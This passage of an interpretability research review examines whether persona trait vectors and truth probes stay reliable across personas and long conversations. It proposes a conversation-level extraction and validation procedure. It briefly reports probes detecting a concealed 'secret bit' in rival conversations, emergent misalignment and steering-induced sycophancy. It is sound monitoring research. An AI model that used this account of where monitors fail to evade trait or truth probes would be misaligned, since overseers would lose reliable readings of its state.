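Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiments. They measured factuality after the answer was in the context, so they can't say whether those activations would have caused the model to give that answer. The steering experiment doesn't settle this, because it used activations at a different token, which play a different role. Asking a question might also change the part the model is playing. They tested only a few conversations and concepts, and they don't know the mechanism behind the changes.

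### Trait vectors under different personas

The most direct evidence about traits comes from *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Trait vectors are usually extracted from a model in its default Assistant persona. In this study, the researchers also extracted them while prompting the model to play other personas. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes worked.

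If a long conversation moves a model into another persona, a vector extracted from the default Assistant may therefore become less accurate when monitoring matters most. But the experiment compared personas created by prompts rather than early and late points in one conversation, so it did not measure how much the vectors would change during a gradual drift.

Two vectors can also differ even when both work. An assertive pirate and an assertive consultant use different words, so averaging their responses would give different vectors even if the model represented assertiveness identically in both. The three vectors for evil that Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared pointed in quite different directions, but all three worked. The link to steering and probe performance is therefore more informative than the difference between the vectors.

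Jayabahu gives another reason for caution about re-extracting a direction in each context. He gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts for the secret-bit game and trained a new probe on the ally conversations under each one. When he used these probes to detect the true bit in conversations with rivals, their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once under a separate reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally conversations. The fixed probe worked under every prompt, so the model's representation of the truth had not reversed along that probe's direction, even though the new probes' low scores made it look as if some prompts had reversed it.

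To test whether a hostility vector derived from the Assistant persona still works in another persona, researchers should apply that same vector to the other persona's hostile and friendly replies. Deriving a new vector from those replies and finding that it looks different would not show that the original has stopped working.

### What a persona believes

Researchers have also used truth probes to test whether a role-playing model represents its character's beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of their eras. They compared false statements that a character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One false statement that Darwin would have believed is that the luminiferous aether transmits light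 waves.

For all 15 characters, prompting alone raised the truth scores of the believable falsehoods relative to other falsehoods, but not into the range of true statements. Light fine-tuning on 300 answers in character gave similar results, raising the believable falsehoods by 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended these falsehoods only 14.2% of the time.

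The truth direction also changed little with this fine-tuning. A newly trained probe had a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.97 in one analysis and 0.82 in another. More intensive character training lowered the similarity to 0.40, and training that caused emergent misalignment lowered it to about 0.58. But emergent misalignment raised the truth scores of false claims more than the character training did, so we can't use a direction's rotation to judge how much the truth scores of particular claims have changed.

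Lampinen and colleagues found that, for some questions, a truth direction can become unreliable during a conversation. This differs from what the results above might suggest, since a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. One likely reason is that their model had apparently spent several turns endorsing the claims they asked about, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues described a character, or gave examples of its biography, and then presented isolated statements. The probes also differed. A probe trained on "Yes" and "No" can learn which answer fits the conversation, which is harder to learn from statements that nobody has asked about.

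Sturgeon and colleagues found that formatting can matter too. They trained their probe on plain-text statements and applied it to the same kind of statements in a chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. They acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

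Even a reading that follows the persona may have little influence on what the model says. In a November post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and their truth-probe readings shifted in the same direction.

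Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the answers did not depend mainly on those directions. A separate probe at the answer position correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A projection can therefore track a persona's answers closely while the model produces them mostly by other means. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is more confident of the effect than of its mechanism.

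### Is factuality a fair test of a trait?

Factuality arguably isn't a character trait. When a model writes as a believer in chakras, treating "chakras have spiritual power" as true helps it predict what the believer will say next. An insult remains an insult whatever the speaker believes, so reversing a direction for hostility would be less useful for prediction.

The reversal of the ethics direction on opposite day is weak evidence against this objection. Ethics is closer to character than basic science is, but Lampinen and colleagues fitted that direction without any opposite-day examples, so it may have represented only the requested answer. The changes in trait vectors under different personas are stronger evidence, because they concern traits such as assertiveness. But a vector can change with the persona without reversing, and it could lose some accuracy while still ranking replies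 correctly.

Fitting a direction across more varied contexts might also help. Jayabahu's results support this, since adding conversations with rivals was enough to recover the secret bit. But Lampinen and colleagues also used two kinds of context, and their direction still reversed. Their opposite-day examples separate the true answer from the requested one, but not from what a mystic would sincerely claim. Varying the context probably helps only if it includes the kind of change that happens later in the conversation.

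*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a view that models have a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones for particular subjects. On this view, the angles between the directions predict how well a probe for one subject will work on another. If traits work the same way, a hostility vector extracted from replies to strangers might work in most conversations but fail in one with a sarcastic old friend.

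The Assistant Axis comes closest to a persona direction fitted across varied contexts, since it averages over hundreds of role vectors. When Lu and colleagues kept the projection onto this axis from falling in long conversations, the models behaved better, which suggests that the axis kept at least some of its meaning. But when Ding and colleagues restored Qwen's projection on the same axis in a coding session, the model did not return to its impersonal manner. The axis was also computed only from replies to single questions, so those examples provide no way to separate persona from whatever else has changed by the 50th turn.

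## How could a vector be estimated from whole conversations and tested?

If a vector estimated from single replies becomes unreliable late in a conversation, estimating it from whole conversations might help. No published study seems to have done this for a character trait by averaging activations and then compared the result with vectors from single replies and single tokens. But researchers have tried parts of this, and their results help in planning a full test.

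### What researchers have already done

The closest attempt is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To study how people respond over time to a chatbot that acts like a friend, they trained a steering vector for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion and personal disclosure, partly on multi-turn conversations. At each of the chatbot's turns, they split the conversation into two branches, one continuing from a relationship-seeking reply and the other from a cold one, so that the vector would work regardless of what the chatbot had said earlier. This turned roughly 4,900 test cases into 16,141 examples.

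Kirk and colleagues used numerical optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to find a vector that made warm replies more likely when added to Llama 3.1 70B's activations and less likely when subtracted. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) also optimises a persona representation, over a simulated dialogue. At every turn, training moves this representation towards the reply the persona would give and away from wrong replies. Testing whether multi-turn examples improve a vector would require training a second vector in the same way on single exchanges.

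One small result suggests that vectors estimated from dialogues may not work better than vectors estimated from plain descriptions of a character. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested their evil vectors on dialogues, the vector from dialogues raised the evil score by 18.8 points and the vector from descriptions raised it by 21.5, but their dialogues were very short.

The best evidence that a single-turn direction can fail in conversation concerns a different property, whether a model has enough information to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes for this property on single questions and applied them unchanged to 423 conversations in which the user reveals the details of a task one at a time. In three of the four models, the probes had AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and later layers, where they had worked best on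 single questions. Probes trained on other conversations scored about 0.93. The direction that separated turns with enough information from turns without it was also 57° to 81° away from the nearest combination of the single-question directions.

Training on conversations made a large difference here, but a classifier based only on which words the user had written did as well as the probes. Whether there is enough information also depends on the whole conversation so far, whereas open hostility can appear in a single reply.

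Vectors built from single replies can still respond to what happens in a conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used the standard procedure to build vectors for six traits in Llama 3.1 8B. They then simulated 12-turn conversations with messages in random order, each meant to bring out one trait or its opposite. With an ordinary assistant, messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on their normalised scale, but those meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The test compared the readings with the purpose of the messages, not with what the model then wrote.

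### A procedure for whole conversations

This procedure is a proposal, since nobody appears to have run it in full. To study hostility, a researcher could choose 50 topics and write ten user messages for each. The model would answer each set of messages twice, once with a system prompt for a hostile persona and once with one for a friendly persona. Both prompts would ask for replies of about the same length.

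Fixed user messages keep the user's side identical in the two conversations. They have to be messages that make sense whatever the model has said, such as "Can you give me an example of that?" *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used follow-ups of this kind in a 20-turn test of steering.

A simulated user would be more realistic, but it would probably answer a hostile model more sharply than a friendly one, so the conversations would also differ in the user's tone. Simulated speakers can also start to imitate each other, which Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, call echoing. They generated 45,000 conversations and reduced drift by rewriting the history from the next speaker's point of view before each reply. In a human evaluation, this also eliminated echoing.

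Some messages should invite hostility and others, such as a request for a list of prime numbers, should not. A judge model would score every reply. The standard procedure discards replies that don't show the trait, but here that would remove the replies to neutral messages, which are the ones that could reveal a lasting state. It would be better to use the scores to accept or reject whole conversations, keeping all ten turns if the persona was hostile whenever a message invited it.

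The researcher would average in three steps. Let a(c, t) be the mean activation over the tokens of reply t in conversation c. With T turns per conversation, the conversation mean is:

m(c) = (1/T) × Σ a(c, t) over all turns t

The vector is the average difference between the two conversations on each topic, over C topics:

v = (1/C) × Σ [m(hostile conversation) − m(friendly conversation)]

Averaging within each turn first gives every reply equal weight regardless of length, as in the standard procedure. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), a speech recognition paper, uses the same kind of nested average so that speakers with many recordings don't count for more than others.

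The turn is a sensible unit for other reasons too. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation of each turn. In one hand-picked example, a chatbot wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. A standard SAE's strongest features, summed over the turn, covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues note that a plain average gives every token equal weight, although models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

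The system prompt remains a problem because the model can draw on it at every turn. The researcher could remove it after generating the conversations, run the model over the bare transcripts and compute a second vector. If the two vectors differed a lot, much of the first one might represent the instruction. But removing a prompt can also change how the model interprets the text. Radmard found that doing so reversed the effect of a dangerous persona.

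Researchers could also compare conversations the model wrote with conversations written by another model. Given the same preceding text, a model computes essentially the same activations whether it is writing a reply or reading it back, so the comparison would test only whether it matters who wrote the words. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results from replayed conversations and from one that Gemma produced itself. If the same is true of traits, researchers could use one carefully matched set of transcripts for many models. Otherwise, they would need to generate new conversations for every model they monitored.

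### Comparing the three vectors

The main test would compare three vectors computed from these conversations at the same layer:

- The last-token vector uses the activation just before the first reply.
- The response-mean vector uses the average over the first reply.
- The conversation-mean vector uses the average over all ten replies.

A response-mean vector that used all ten replies from each conversation would be the same as the conversation-mean vector. If it used one random reply from each conversation, it would be noisier but would approach the conversation-mean vector as the number of conversations grew. If it used only first replies, it would miss information that appears only in later turns, however many conversations were added. A researcher should therefore compute both the random-reply and first-reply vectors. Comparing the conversation-mean vector with the random-reply vector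 shows how much noise the extra turns remove, and comparing it with the first-reply vector shows whether later turns contain anything new.

A last-token vector computed from the token before each of the ten replies would also help, because it would include late context without averaging over the tokens of a reply.

The researcher should then use every vector to take readings at the last token before a reply, over the whole reply and over the conversation so far. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a good result came from the vector or from where the reading was taken. Karny and colleagues estimated vectors from activations averaged over responses, then took readings at the last prompt token. These readings closely followed how strongly the system prompt had asked for each trait (R² of at least 0.90). A single token was therefore enough for the reading, though the reading may have reflected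 the instruction in the prompt.

The original vectors, applied unchanged, would have to separate hostile from friendly replies in three new sets of conversations: one on new topics, one continued to the 30th turn, and one with other personas, such as a pirate or a tired nurse. The researcher would decide in advance what counts as a meaningful difference, such as 0.05 in AUROC. Kamiński and colleagues recorded this kind of decision rule before each analysis.

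Testing the vectors at only one layer might favour one of them by chance. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares sources of activations for steering by trying many layers and strengths and reporting the best accuracy for each source. This is fairer, but the best of many results is partly due to luck. A second round of tests could use each vector's best layer, chosen on conversations that are not used in those tests.

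| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The conversation-mean vector does better on late turns or other personas than the first-reply vectors, even when those come from many more conversations | Supports the long-context claim, because later turns contain something that first replies lack |
| The conversation-mean vector does better with 50 conversations, but the gap closes with more data | Extra turns only reduce noise, and extra prompts would do the same |
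| Last-token vectors and readings do as well as averages everywhere | Refutes the claim for this trait and model |
| Every vector works on new topics and fails on other personas | The direction depends on the persona, and longer conversations don't solve the problem |

The third result would be convincing only if the test included enough conversations to detect a difference of 0.05.

### How many conversations?

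Ten turns of one conversation are not ten independent observations, because they share a topic, a history and a persona. Suppose that any two replies in the same conversation have projections with a correlation of ρ = 0.6, after allowing for whether the persona is hostile or friendly. The number of independent replies that would give an equally precise average is:

C × T / (1 + (T − 1) × ρ)

For 50 conversations of ten turns, this is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 500 / 6.4, or about 78. The idea is the same as for the effective number of tokens, except that the correlation here doesn't fall with distance.

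| Conversations | Turns in each | Total replies | Equivalent independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 81 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 147 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Doubling the number of conversations doubles the effective sample size, but making each one twice as long barely increases it. With ρ = 0.6, conversations on 50 topics can't provide more information than 50 / 0.6, or about 83, independent replies, however long they run. Long conversations are still needed to test late turns, but adding more conversations is a more efficient way to reduce noise.

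With 50 hostile and 50 friendly conversations, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their average projections would be about 0.31 standard deviations of a single reply. Treating all 500 replies as independent would give a margin of about 0.12, making the results look about 2.5 times as precise as they are. Pairing the conversations by topic may narrow the margin, because subtracting one conversation's average from the other's removes whatever the two have in common.

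The value of 0.6 is only an example, and a researcher would have to estimate it from a pilot study. Whatever the value, every calculation should treat the conversation as the unit. The researcher should resample whole conversations to estimate uncertainty. The researcher should also put all of a conversation's turns in either the training set or the test set, as Kirk and colleagues did with the branches of each conversation.

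### Checking what the vector measures

A basic check is to divide the conversations into two random halves, compute a vector from each and measure the angle between the two vectors. In Kamiński and colleagues' single-question datasets, this angle was 14° to 29°, so the 57° to 81° between their single-question and conversation directions was much more than noise. The same comparison would show whether first-reply and conversation-mean vectors differ by more than noise. But agreement between halves doesn't show that a vector measures hostility. If the hostile replies were shorter in both halves, both vectors would partly measure length.

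To check whether the vector merely tracks topic, style or length, the researcher could train simple classifiers on each reply's words, length and turn number. If these classifiers identified hostile replies as well as the vector did, the test would provide no evidence that the vector measures anything beyond those features. Turn number can matter a lot. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same number, their conversation probes' AUROC fell from about 0.93 to between 0.76 and 0.86.

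A stricter test keeps the words almost constant. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only a number in each message, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken, and their emotion readings changed with the danger. To test for hostility, the researcher could place the same curt reply after a friendly conversation history and after a belittling one.

The researcher could also remove from the vector the main directions of variation in neutral transcripts, using enough directions to account for half the variance, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. For conversation-mean vectors, the neutral transcripts should be as long as the conversations used to estimate the vector, so that they include changes that come with length alone.

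A vector meant to measure one trait can also measure a related one. As Kirk and colleagues increased the strength of their relationship-seeking vector from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The two traits may be linked in the model or in the training examples, but either way, a high reading on this vector could reflect relationship-seeking or sycophancy.

Random baselines show how well a meaningless direction could perform. The researcher could randomly swap the hostile and friendly labels within each pair of conversations, recompute the vector and repeat this many times. The resulting vectors still reflect the topics and general variation in the data, so they are harder to beat than directions drawn at random from the whole activation space. The labels have to be swapped for whole conversations, because swapping them for individual turns would make the baseline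 unrealistically weak.

The judge that selects the conversations should not also score the test. If it rates blunt replies as hostile, it will select blunt examples and then give a high score to a vector that detects bluntness. Kirk and colleagues used one model to filter their examples, another to compare candidate vectors, and 297 people to check the result. Participants' ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength of steering, with no significant loss of coherence. Ding and colleagues compared their judge's scores with six features of each response that a program can measure.

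The researcher has to treat human ratings as the standard and test the projections against them. In their main experiment, Karny and colleagues instead treated the projections as the standard and measured how close 246 people's ratings of a chatbot's traits came to them. Participants who could see the projections on screen gave closer ratings, which shows that they could use the display but not that the projections were right. In a separate check, three people's ratings of 60 system prompts differed from the intended trait level by an average of about one point out of ten. This supports the prompts' trait labels but doesn't test the projections during a conversation.

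### Steering over many turns

Steering tests should scale all the vectors to the same length, apply them at the same strength, and measure both the trait and fluency at every turn, because steering can get worse over a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* reports steering Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns. With a difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were fluent and showed the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

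These were concepts, not character traits. The researchers also chose each method's settings using the first turn, but a steering strength that works for one reply may be too high once steered replies fill the context. Choosing the strength on long conversations would make the comparison of all three vectors fairer.

Users can also try to change the model's manner in the middle of a conversation, which Kirk and colleagues simulated with requests such as "act more like a tool". At steering strengths of ±1.5, the relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 10, while the scores of models given their manner by a prompt moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. This shows how well constant steering resists a request, but it doesn't show how the unsteered model behaves.

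Kirk and colleagues later had about 2,000 people talk to steered models every weekday for four weeks. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and the model began the next one with either no memory of the last or a written summary of it. The experiment therefore tested how weeks of exposure affect people, but not how the vector performs in one very long context.
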